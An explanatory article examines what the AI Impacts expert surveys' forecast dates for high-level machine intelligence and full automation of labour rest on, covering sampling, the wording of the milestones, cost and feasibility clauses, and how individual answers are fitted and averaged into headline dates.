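# Forecasts of High-Level Machine Intelligence and the Full Automation of Labour: What the Predicted Dates Rest On

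## The surveys of AI researchers and the two questions they asked

Since at least 2009, survey teams have asked AI researchers when machines will match people at most or all kinds of work. Probably the best known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led it each time. Its questions cover single tasks, such as folding laundry or translating a text, whole occupations, and when machines will outdo people at everything. They also cover what good or harm might follow.

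In the newest round of the survey, the respondents' combined forecast gives an even chance that machines will outperform human workers at every task by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation will be automatable by 2098. These two dates get most of the attention. They have been at least fifty years apart in every round, even though occupations seem to consist of tasks, which would suggest similar dates.

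### Who took part

For the first round, in May and June 2016, the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML. Both are leading conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and most research in that field appears at conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 researchers, or 21%, responded. Most respondents worked at universities.

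The 2022 survey covered the same two conferences and received 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, contacted around 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. To the team's knowledge, this was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. Adding venues seems not to have spoiled the comparison with 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on these two rounds, found that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same opinions as the whole sample.

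The fourth round went out in December 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts said the results would appear "soon", and it published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of authors from the same six venues and received 2,052 answers, a rate of 10%. Removing people who had been invited by mistake left 1,580 for the analysis. These are the current figures, though the answers are now two years old.

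AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told respondents on its opening page that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainty, and asked for their "current best guesses". To keep the survey to about a quarter of an hour, the team randomly assigns questions to each person, so most questions reach only part of the sample. Some readers have wrongly inferred from the smaller numbers that people skipped the awkward questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, in 2023 an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and even the most-skipped question had a 90% response rate.

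### Every task, or every occupation

The random paths matter most for the question about machines surpassing people altogether. It has two versions, and each respondent sees only one. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first version and 774 answered the second. The gap between the two headline dates is therefore a difference between the answers of two randomly chosen groups. No researcher gave both dates, so none had the chance to notice the mismatch.

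The first version concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The survey's definition is met when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that does the work better but costs more than a human worker does not qualify, nor does one that needs human help. Grace and colleagues wanted to capture what people mean by "human-level AI". They started from an earlier survey's definition, which required machines only to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, and deliberately made it stricter. Their dates should therefore be later than those from surveys with looser definitions.

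The second version concerns full automation of labour (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable". The question requires only that "machines could be built" to do this for any occupation, so FAOL could be reached before anyone has built the machines or replaced workers with them.

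Both versions include instructions to ignore any respect in which being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The definition of FAOL could therefore be met while every surgeon still had a job, provided that machines able to replace them all were feasible. Readers of the results easily overlook this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the question's instructions.

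The two questions also appear in different contexts. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question comes at the end of a series. Respondents first predict when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and predict a date for that too, before answering the question about all occupations. Grace and colleagues say in the journal paper that they do not know what accounts for the gap between the answers, and after the fourth round the team still finds its size unclear.

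### Six dates from 2016

The survey has always asked about narrower achievements as well as the two broad questions. In 2016, for example, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at translation by 2024 and at school essays by 2026. The corresponding dates were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople, 2049 for authors of bestsellers and 2053 for surgeons.

The abstract of the 2017 paper lists forecasts for tasks and occupations together, but they come from separate parts of the questionnaire. Translation, writing an essay and writing a bestseller are among the 32 task milestones in the 2016 survey. Each milestone went to a random subset of respondents, sometimes as few as 24 people. Truck driving, retail work and surgery are whole occupations, from the series of questions that leads up to full automation of labour (FAOL).

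Grace (2017) warned readers about this in *Some survey results!*, soon after the paper came out. Its timeline put mathematical research well before the AI researcher, but the first was a narrow task and the second an entire job. Even perfectly consistent respondents should expect a job to take longer to automate than a similar-sounding task, so the gap doesn't show that they thought AI research was harder. It was also unclear whether people approached the narrow questions as they did the HLMI version or the occupations version, which drew much more cautious answers. For the same reason, the four-year gap between the bestseller (2049) and the surgeon (2053) is weak evidence of which is harder for a machine.

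### The headline dates

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team combines these into one curve for the whole group. The table shows the years in which that curve reaches 10% and 50%.

| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
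| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

Some of these figures have been published with different values. The 2017 paper gave waiting times (9 and 45 years for HLMI, 20 and 122 for FAOL), and the dates in the table are those times added to 2016, so the 50% date for FAOL is 2138. The main text of the 2025 journal paper has 2136, perhaps because the abstract of the 2017 paper rounds the wait to 120 years. The 2022 survey's 50% date for HLMI was first reported as 2059 but also appears as 2060. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the journal paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to small changes in their code and data cleaning. A dash in the table means that the source, either the journal paper's main text or Portfolio's report, gives no 10% date.

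The HLMI forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next survey. The predicted wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey. The FAOL forecast moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the next survey and 18 years earlier in the one after that.

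The 10% dates deserve more attention than they get. The combined forecast from 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and the 2023 forecast gave it the same chance by 2027. Quoting only 2047, the 50% date from the 2023 survey, leaves out that its respondents collectively thought a much earlier arrival was unlikely but plausible.

### The researchers who did not answer

In the two latest rounds, 85 to 90% of the invited researchers did not respond. If their views differ from those of the respondents, the predicted dates misrepresent the field. A low response rate does not prove that they differ, and these rates are ordinary. The journal paper cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

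The survey team tried to reduce selection bias. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting or deterring people with strong views on AI's dangers. The team also paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, compared with 73% in 2022.

In 2016 Grace and colleagues looked up 399 researchers who had not responded to the survey and found that they differed only slightly from respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This rules out a large bias from those four traits but, as they acknowledge, not from traits they could not measure. The 2023 comparison found two larger differences. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the population, which limits the possible error. Researchers who had done their undergraduate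 studies in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. Their lower participation affects the dates more, because they expect HLMI sooner than their colleagues do. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it an even chance within 74. A balanced sample would therefore probably have produced a somewhat earlier date for HLMI.

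The survey may also attract people who care strongly about the future of AI. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and 10.3% about its social impacts, so such people cannot make up much of the sample. AI Impacts also has a stronger argument, which is that respondents who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else on the risk of human extinction. The FAQ contains no similar test for the predicted dates, and the case against bias in those dates rests mostly on demographics.

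The most serious gap may be in who was invited. Portfolio reports the team's view that the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers see the strongest systems first, and including more of them might well make the predicted dates earlier. The heads of the leading laboratories expect much more progress than the median member of a separate expert panel that Portfolio also cites, but they have products to sell, and their staff may not share their optimism.

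Including researchers from outside machine learning would probably have changed the forecast less. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a broader group an almost identical HLMI question. The median date for an even chance was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts, compared with 2057 in ESPAI (this time a plain median).

### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might not be good at prediction. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect AI. Specialists in other fields have a poor record of prediction. The 2017 paper cites a long-running study in which political experts predicted events less well than crude statistical extrapolation did.

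The answers are a further reason for doubt. On many questions, respondents differ so widely that most of them must be far from the right answer, whatever it is. The dates they give also change with differences in wording that should not matter to someone with a settled view.

In the forecasts' favour, the authors point out that AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are not. Progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has also been surprisingly regular over long periods, which gives people who follow a field closely a trend to extrapolate. AI Impacts adds that governments deciding whether to speed up or restrain a technology rely on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of a few thousand informed people are often better than the unstated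 guesses of whoever is in charge. It still advises treating the numbers as rough estimates.

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave 20 of the 32 task milestones at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Grace and colleagues noted at the time that events would show how reliable such forecasts are.

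## What it means for a machine to be able to do a task

Whether those forecasts came true depends on what it means for a machine to be able to do a task. The survey uses one test for single tasks, another for whole occupations and a third for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A machine can pass one test and fail the others.

### Three tests of capability

The test for single tasks is the easiest to pass. AI Impacts told respondents to treat a task as feasible if a top lab could get a machine to do it in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. If a leading lab could build a laundry-folding robot in eleven months, folding laundry is already feasible, even if the lab never starts. The test also ignores running costs. Someone who waits for a demonstration will therefore tend to date a milestone late, by up to a year if a lab starts on the task immediately and by much longer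 if no lab is interested.

The test for occupations is stricter because unaided machines must beat human workers on both quality and cost. Suppose a robot folds shirts as quickly and neatly as a shop employee but costs $200 an hour to run. It meets the laundry milestone, but a job consisting only of folding shirts would still not be automatable.

HLMI extends the same comparison to every task. Respondents estimate the probability of HLMI "existing", whereas full automation of labour (FAOL) requires only that machines "could be built". On a literal reading, FAOL is less demanding in this respect, even though its predicted date is later. No respondent could compare the two wordings, so probably few thought much about the verb.

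| | Single task | Occupation | HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Differs from task to task | Better than human workers | Better than human workers at every task |
| Cost | Any cost a top lab can bear | Lower than human workers' | Lower than human workers' |
| Human help | Only some wordings exclude it | None | None |
| Existing machine | Not necessary | Not necessary | Necessary, on a literal reading |
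| Advantages of being human | No instruction | Respondents ignore them | Respondents ignore them |

### What a milestone leaves open

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Testing for this means choosing a set of cases and a condition for success. They give the example of testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the testers show him only Yuan dynasty vases, his score is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that Yuan and Ming forgeries are alike. The survey's milestones leave several such choices to the reader.

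Whether a machine can do a task depends most obviously on whose performance it has to match. In a caption in their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues describe every milestone as matching or surpassing human experts or professionals, but the full wordings in the same paper set different standards. The standard is a novice for playing an unfamiliar computer game, a typical human for transcribing speech in a noisy room, and the fastest runners in the world for a 5-kilometre race through city streets. The combined forecast in 2016 gave machines an even chance of translating about as well as an untrained bilingual within 8 years. It gave them an even chance within 16.6 years of deciphering a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, with a single bilingual document as the key. The second task is harder in other ways too, so the higher standard explains only part of the difference.

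Even an ordinary phrase such as "a typical human" can be unclear. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it in their 2012–13 survey, whose definition of HLMI was the starting point for the stricter one in ESPAI. As they recall in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom also regretted not explaining "most human professions", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work.

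It is also unclear whether a machine can do a task if it needs human help. All seven milestones that Grace and colleagues added in 2023, such as building a payment website and wiring a house, exclude further human input once the machine has its instructions. Most of the older milestones don't mention help. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, a model might be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers who use it succeed. By the same reasoning, a novelist who produces a bestseller with a chatbot's help has not shown that the chatbot can write one.

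Reliability gets even less attention, and most wordings give no success rate. The StarCraft milestone specifies winning at least half the time, and the one on mathematical research requires a machine to prove publishable theorems "routinely". For the milestone on famous unsolved problems, solving one problem from a list is enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, uses two thresholds for the probability of success. Success is practically impossible below the lower one, while a model above the higher one solves the problem dependably, which distinguishes an ability from "lucky guesses". The higher threshold can lie anywhere up to certainty, so someone still has to choose it.

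Whether a milestone counts as reached can depend on how many attempts the system gets and on what counts as human help. Suppose one in a hundred of a system's novels is good enough for the bestseller list. Any single novel has a 99% chance of failing, but the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An editor would have to read all 300 to pick the best one, so whether the system "can write" such a novel also depends on whether the editor's work counts as human help.

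A single failure is weak evidence that a machine can't do a task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes, including an ambiguous question, a chance slip and a fault in the software that reads the answer. The paper therefore defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar cases. Applying this definition to a milestone requires knowing which cases the milestone covers. The LEGO milestone covers "any" set, but the laundry milestone doesn't specify the garments.

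### Six milestones as respondents saw them

Folding laundry is the easiest of the well-known milestones to judge. The machine must work "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A test would time the machine against shop employees and have someone judge the neatness of the folding. The standard is fairly demanding, because people who fold clothes for a living are probably faster than most people. But the wording doesn't specify whether the robot starts from a flat pile or a tangled basket, or which items it must fold. A robot could pass with T-shirts and fail with fitted sheets.

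Translation can also be tested fairly, by having readers compare a machine's translation with a person's without knowing which is which. The 2017 abstract describes this milestone as AI outperforming humans, but the wording requires only a translation "about as good" as one by a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". A professional translator could easily beat a machine that met this standard. The wording covers "most types of text" and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. A machine could therefore fail at poetry and still pass, but the testers would first have to agree on a list of text types.

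The history essay must be one that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". The hypothetical "would" causes no difficulty, because anyone can test it by mixing machine-written essays with others for teachers to grade. The plagiarism condition is less clear. The short label in the journal paper describes the essays as "unique" and written "without plagiarizing", but an essay can borrow all its ideas and still pass the detectors. In 2016 plagiarism detectors mainly looked for copied passages. Schools now also use programs that try to recognise machine-written prose, and the wording doesn't specify whether an essay must pass those too.

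For telephone banking, a machine must serve customers "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans". The service includes one-off requests, such as explaining part of the bank's website. A bank could judge this from complaints and repeat calls, but outsiders would rarely see its records. Some callers may also be annoyed simply because they are dealing with a machine. The questions on single tasks contain no instruction to ignore such attitudes, so on a literal reading this annoyance counts against the machine.

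The bestseller and hit-song milestones are different because no direct observation can settle them. The novel or short story must be "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list", and the song "good enough to reach the US Top 40". Both are claims about what would happen under suitable conditions. Sales also depend on publicity, timing and the author's name, so a machine's novel could be good enough and still sell few copies, while a bad one could reach the list because people were curious about a book by a machine. If readers compared machine-written stories with listed ones without knowing which were which, their ratings would be decent evidence, though they wouldn't measure sales.

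The short versions hide this problem. The 2017 abstract refers to "writing a bestselling book", which sounds like an event anyone could look up. It also suggests a longer work than the full wording requires, since a short story would qualify. The Top 40 milestone has one requirement that is easy to check, which is that the system must deliver the complete song as an audio file, not just a tune for human musicians to record. Its companion milestone, a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift, avoids the counterfactual because a listening test would settle it.

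### Tasks where being human is an advantage

The instruction to ignore the advantages of being human includes only one example, the jury member. Without such a clause, a single job that the law reserves for people could postpone HLMI forever.

The instruction concerns aspects of a task, so it does not exclude jury service altogether. Jurors listen to witnesses, weigh evidence and argue with each other, and machines might become better at all of that. The instruction still counts this work and sets aside only the fact that machines are not eligible to serve.

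Other jobs are harder to divide. A priest writes sermons, looks after a building, visits the dying and performs rites. If a church holds that only an ordained person can give absolution, a machine that recites the words perfectly has not given it, so the clause clearly applies. It is much less clear whether the clause also covers comforting the dying.

For a live performer, the clause may remove nearly everything the audience pays for. Recordings already reproduce the sound of a piano, yet people buy concert tickets, partly to watch a person do something difficult. If respondents ignore that advantage, the pianist's occupation becomes automatable as soon as machines play better and more cheaply, even if every concert hall still employs pianists. Similarly, a robot that beat the fastest runners over 5 kilometres would meet one of the survey's milestones, but people would still want to watch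 human races.

Nursing is the most important of these cases because so much of the work could be counted as either inside or outside the test. Giving drugs, dressing wounds and lifting patients clearly count, but reassurance might not. One way to decide is to ask whether the benefit depends on the patient knowing that the nurse is human. If a calm voice and steady hands are what help, a machine could in principle provide them, and one that doesn't is worse at the job. But no technical improvement would let a machine provide comfort that comes from another person choosing to sit by the bed. The survey provides no such rule, so respondents had to decide for themselves what to count.

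A study of public attitudes gives some idea of how much paid work people would accept machines doing. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating a sample. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that participants first considered today's AI and then an AI that outperformed people at lower cost, which is close to the forecasting survey's own definition. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. According to the abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post on the study, 12% of occupations remained off-limits on moral grounds however good the AI was. On a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7, automating the work of clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and athletes 5.52, compared with 2.17 for file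 clerks.

The 12% is a share of occupations, so it doesn't measure how much work the clause removes. Childcare workers count the same as administrative law judges, however many of each there are. The study also measured moral objections, and someone can prefer a human pianist without thinking a mechanical one is wrong. Childcare workers also cook and tidy up, and the clause would not exclude those tasks. The figure suggests that people want to keep only a minority of occupations entirely human. The clause may have a larger effect through the parts it removes from many other jobs.

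The clause excludes very little if it covers only rules about who may do a job, but if it covers any value that people place on human attention, it excludes much of care, teaching, worship and entertainment. On the broader reading, HLMI could arrive while a large share of people still had paid work that they were better placed to do than any machine.

### Cheaper than which wage?

Machines must also do the work "more cheaply than human workers", but human wages can fall because of the machines. Suppose a machine does an hour's worth of human work for $20, while people charge $30. If competition then pushes the wage down to $18, the machine is no longer cheaper, though it works as well as before. The work would still count as automatable if the machine were compared with the wages people earned before it arrived. The survey doesn't specify which wages to use.

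Car washing in Britain shows that cheap labour can displace machines. Automatic car washes were a mature technology, yet petrol stations had over 1,100 fewer of them by 2016 than a decade earlier, according to the trade publication PetrolPlaza. The BBC's *Hand car washes should be licensed say MPs* reports that hand washing grew to 80% of the sector. A parliamentary committee concluded that cheap hand washing had pushed the machines out. Convenience also helped hand washing grow. The committee's chair, Mary Creagh, told PoliticsHome that the hand-washing businesses hid widespread exploitation, including illegally low pay. Whether machines wash cars "more cheaply" may therefore depend on whether the comparison includes workers whose employers break the law.

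The same problem could affect the entire economy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages in the model converge to what the computing power needed to reproduce human work could earn in its best alternative use. An hour of human work then costs about as much as the machine equivalent. If "more cheaply" refers to wages at the time, HLMI might never quite arrive in this world, because people and machines would cost the same for some tasks. This would be an odd result for a definition meant to capture human-level AI.

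The reading that best fits "feasibility, not adoption" compares the machine's cost with what people would earn if they were not competing with machines. This reading avoids the odd result, but nobody can observe that wage once automation is widespread.

It is also unclear whether the cost of a machine includes the cost of developing it. For a common job this hardly matters, because the development cost is spread over millions of hours of work. But "every task" includes work that only a few dozen people do, such as repairing a rare type of organ. Developing a machine for that might cost more than those people together earn in decades. A respondent who included development costs could reasonably give a much later date than one who considered only running costs.

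### From a demonstration to common use

People who say that AI "can do" something may mean anything from one successful attempt to everyday use. An imaginary telephone banking system shows how much the evidence differs between these meanings.

A company publishes a recording of its system helping a caller order a replacement card. The recording proves that the system can succeed at least once, but the company chose the request and may have chosen the best of several recordings.

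Researchers then give the system a benchmark of 1,000 typical requests, and it handles 92% of them correctly. This is better evidence of reliability, but the failures may be concentrated in one important kind of request. If all 80 were among 100 requests about fraud, the system would handle only 20% of those correctly. Harding and Sharadin add that a test has to resemble real use. Typed requests from a file won't show how the system copes with a frightened customer on a bad phone line.

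Next, the company sells the system to banks. A sale shows that a bank expects the system to be worth its price, but not that the system works unaided, because the bank may pass difficult calls to human staff. To decide whether the operator's occupation was automatable, one would need to know how well the system performed without those staff, and at what cost.

Legal permission to do a task is separate from the ability to do it. A regulator might forbid a capable system from changing account details because nobody has settled who pays for mistakes, or allow a mediocre one because the bank accepts liability. Neither decision changes what the machine can do, so none of the survey's three tests depends on legal permission.

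Even when most callers finally speak to the machine, the system may not have reached the milestone, since a bank might accept more annoyed customers in exchange for lower costs. Adoption can come before the capability that the survey describes, long after it, or never. In Restrepo's model, computing power goes first to the work that limits growth, and some other work may be left to people even though machines could do it. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason. That work would still count as automatable in the survey if machines could do it better and more cheaply.

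## How thousands of answers become one date

Respondents interpret the questions for themselves and answer in numbers. The survey team turns these numbers into a date, such as 2047, in a few simple steps, but some of the steps involve choices that can move the date by decades.

### From three numbers to a curve

Each respondent is randomly assigned one of two forms of forecasting question for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities form, AI Impacts (2022) asked "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI. In the fixed-years form, respondents gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Other timing questions use 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 in the HLMI question began as a mistake in an earlier round, and that they kept it for consistency.

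With either form, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The team first removes impossible answers, such as a 60% chance within 10 years but only a 40% chance within 20. In 2023 this rule removed 555 of the 17,793 answers about timing, and those 555 came from 206 people. The team also corrects obvious slips. For example, it changes "2033" to 10 when someone enters it as a number of years.

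Each respondent gives only three points, so the team fits a curve to estimate the probabilities for other years. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, for example, isn't asked about year 12. The team uses a gamma curve, a standard shape for waiting times, which starts at 0% today and rises towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, one setting its shape and the other stretching it over a longer or shorter period. A computer searches for the pair that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three points.

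Suppose someone gives the median (middle) answers from 2023: a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve can reach 10% at 4.9 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 53, so it fits these answers well. It also gives the chance for the years in between, such as about 30% by year 12.

Other answers fit badly, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers can usually match two points but not three. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers he examined. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000.

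Adamczewski attributes the poor fits to the use of squared gaps. With this measure, an error of five percentage points counts the same at 50% as at 99%, although it represents a much larger change of belief near certainty. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. The poor fits therefore misrepresent some individuals but barely affect the headline dates.

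### The average of all the curves

The team then averages the curves year by year, giving each respondent equal weight. The aggregate forecast for 2040, for example, is the average of the probabilities for that year across all respondents' curves. The 50% date is the year in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

The 50% date is therefore the midpoint of the averaged curve, not the average of the respondents' own dates or the middle respondent's date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the survey "puts the median at 2047". That year is the curve's midpoint, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that half of the researchers expect HLMI by then.

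An imaginary survey of three people shows the difference. For simplicity, suppose each person's probability that the event happens within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the number of years until that person's 50% date. The probability that it hasn't happened halves every *m* years, so the probability that it has is 50% after *m* years, 75% after 2*m* and 87.5% after 3*m*. Ana's *m* is 10 years and Ben's is 30. Carla thinks the event will never happen, so her probability is always zero.

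After 37 years, Ana's curve is at 92%, Ben's at 57% and Carla's at 0%, so the average is about 50%. The group's 50% date is therefore later than both Ana's and Ben's. The average can never pass 67%, because Carla's curve stays at 0%.

One could instead take the median of the three probabilities in each year. Ben's is always in the middle, so the median curve is his. It reaches 50% after 30 years and 80% after about 70.

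| | 10% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean curve | 3.6 years | 37 years | Never |
| Median curve | 4.6 years | 30 years | 70 years |

Ana's answer makes the mean curve rise sooner, and Carla's makes it level off. The median curve does not depend on how extreme their answers are. If Carla changed hers from "never" to "in 40 years", the mean curve would shift a great deal but the median curve would not move.

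Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real answers. For HLMI, full automation of labour (FAOL) and all four occupations, the mean gives earlier dates than the median at low probabilities and later dates at high ones. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), a mathematical study of such methods, shows that averaging probability curves tends to spread the result out. This can help when individual forecasters are overconfident, as some of these respondents probably are. For instance, more than a quarter of those asked how likely it was that the job of retail salesperson would be automatable by 2073 answered 100%.

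An average can describe a view that hardly anyone holds. Adamczewski's charts for FAOL in 2080 and 2100 show one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. An average close to 50% for those years mostly reflects disagreement between the two groups.

### "Never" and the distant future

Some respondents enter "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. In 2023 the team replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years, which effectively produces a flat line at zero, like Carla's. In 2022 it had used the largest number any other respondent gave.

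The choice matters more for high probabilities than for the 50% date. If the team recorded Carla's answer as an *m* of 1,000 years, the mean curve would reach 50% after just under 36 years instead of 37, but 80% after about 740 years instead of never. Grace and colleagues report that the exact size of the 2023 replacement made no difference to their results, as one would expect, since 10 million years and 100 million years give almost the same curve over the next few centuries.

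Very few people seem to have answered "never". According to Adamczewski, the plain average of the FAOL answers for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. Three answers of 100 million years among the roughly 390 people who received this form would be enough to produce an average that large. The team doesn't average the years directly because a handful of people would outweigh everyone else.

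When the question fixes the years, nobody needs to write "never", because people can enter 0% three times. The median answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. These answers don't include a date for 50%, so it has to come from a curve fitted to them. A gamma curve that fits the three answers closely reaches 50% after about 160 years. A lognormal curve, another standard shape, fits them equally well but reaches 50% after about 230 years, so the answers give no reason to prefer either date.

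The 50-year horizon in the 2023 survey ended in 2073. The 50% date for FAOL, 2116, is 43 years later, so it depends partly on the fitted curves. The dates for higher probabilities depend on the curves even more. When Adamczewski recalculated the FAOL forecast with the original method, it didn't reach 80% until 2843, which is little evidence of what any respondent believed.

The late date for FAOL isn't just an artefact, though. People who received the fixed-probabilities form had to name years themselves, and their median answers were 70 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. Adamczewski also tried several other families of curves, which made little difference to the combined forecast. The 50% date for HLMI is even less likely to be an artefact, because 2047 lies well within the period that both forms covered.

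### The effect of the question's form

The form of the question affects the result much more than the shape of the curve does. In 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years for the 875 people who answered the HLMI question under fixed probabilities, and after 34 years for the 837 who answered under fixed years. The forecast for both groups together reached 50% after 24 years, slightly below the midpoint of 25.5, because the team averages curves and not dates.

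The same difference appears in the raw answers, so the fitted curves didn't create it. Given fixed probabilities, the median respondent expected an even chance of HLMI after 20 years. Given fixed years, respondents put the chance at a median of 30% after 20 years and 50% after 40. Answers about retail salespeople differed in the same way. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, but about 85% of those asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

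The two forms should produce the same forecast. Someone who answers "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50% should also answer "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. Grace and colleagues reported in 2017 that the form affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey, as well as in their pilot studies. Earlier forecasting research had found similar differences but had not clearly shown which form was more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

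Respondents asked when HLMI will be 90% likely may take the question to imply that it eventually will be, whereas sceptics asked for its probability within 20 years may feel freer to enter zero. This is only a guess, and the survey wasn't designed to test it.

The 17-year gap between the two question forms is larger than the 13-year change in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, which attracted far more attention. The change over time is still real, because both rounds used both forms. Among people who received the fixed-probabilities form, the date given for a 50% chance of HLMI moved about 12 years earlier, with a margin of error from roughly 8 to 17 years. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner than it is for any particular date.

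AI Impacts keeps using several versions of its questions to learn when seemingly unimportant differences in wording change the answers. Averaging the versions gives a compromise date, but it can't show which version is closer to what respondents believe.

### Adamczewski's alternative curve

Adamczewski made four changes to the analysis of the 2023 survey. He used flexible curves instead of gamma curves and the median instead of the mean, showed how widely individual forecasts differed, and combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast. The table compares his results with those he got by recalculating the dates with the original method. That recalculation gives a 50% date for FAOL of 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

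| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast looks much more definite than the other two, with only 55 years between its 20% and 80% dates, partly because it uses the median. When respondents fall into two groups, one near zero and the other near 100%, the median can move from near zero to near 100% within a few decades as people's curves rise. The mean changes more gradually because it averages both groups.

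Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean, which he calls a reasonable option. He chose the median for its convenience. One can combine forecasts by taking the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He expected both methods to give the same curve, though he had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, an earlier paper, had already shown that they are equivalent under certain conditions.

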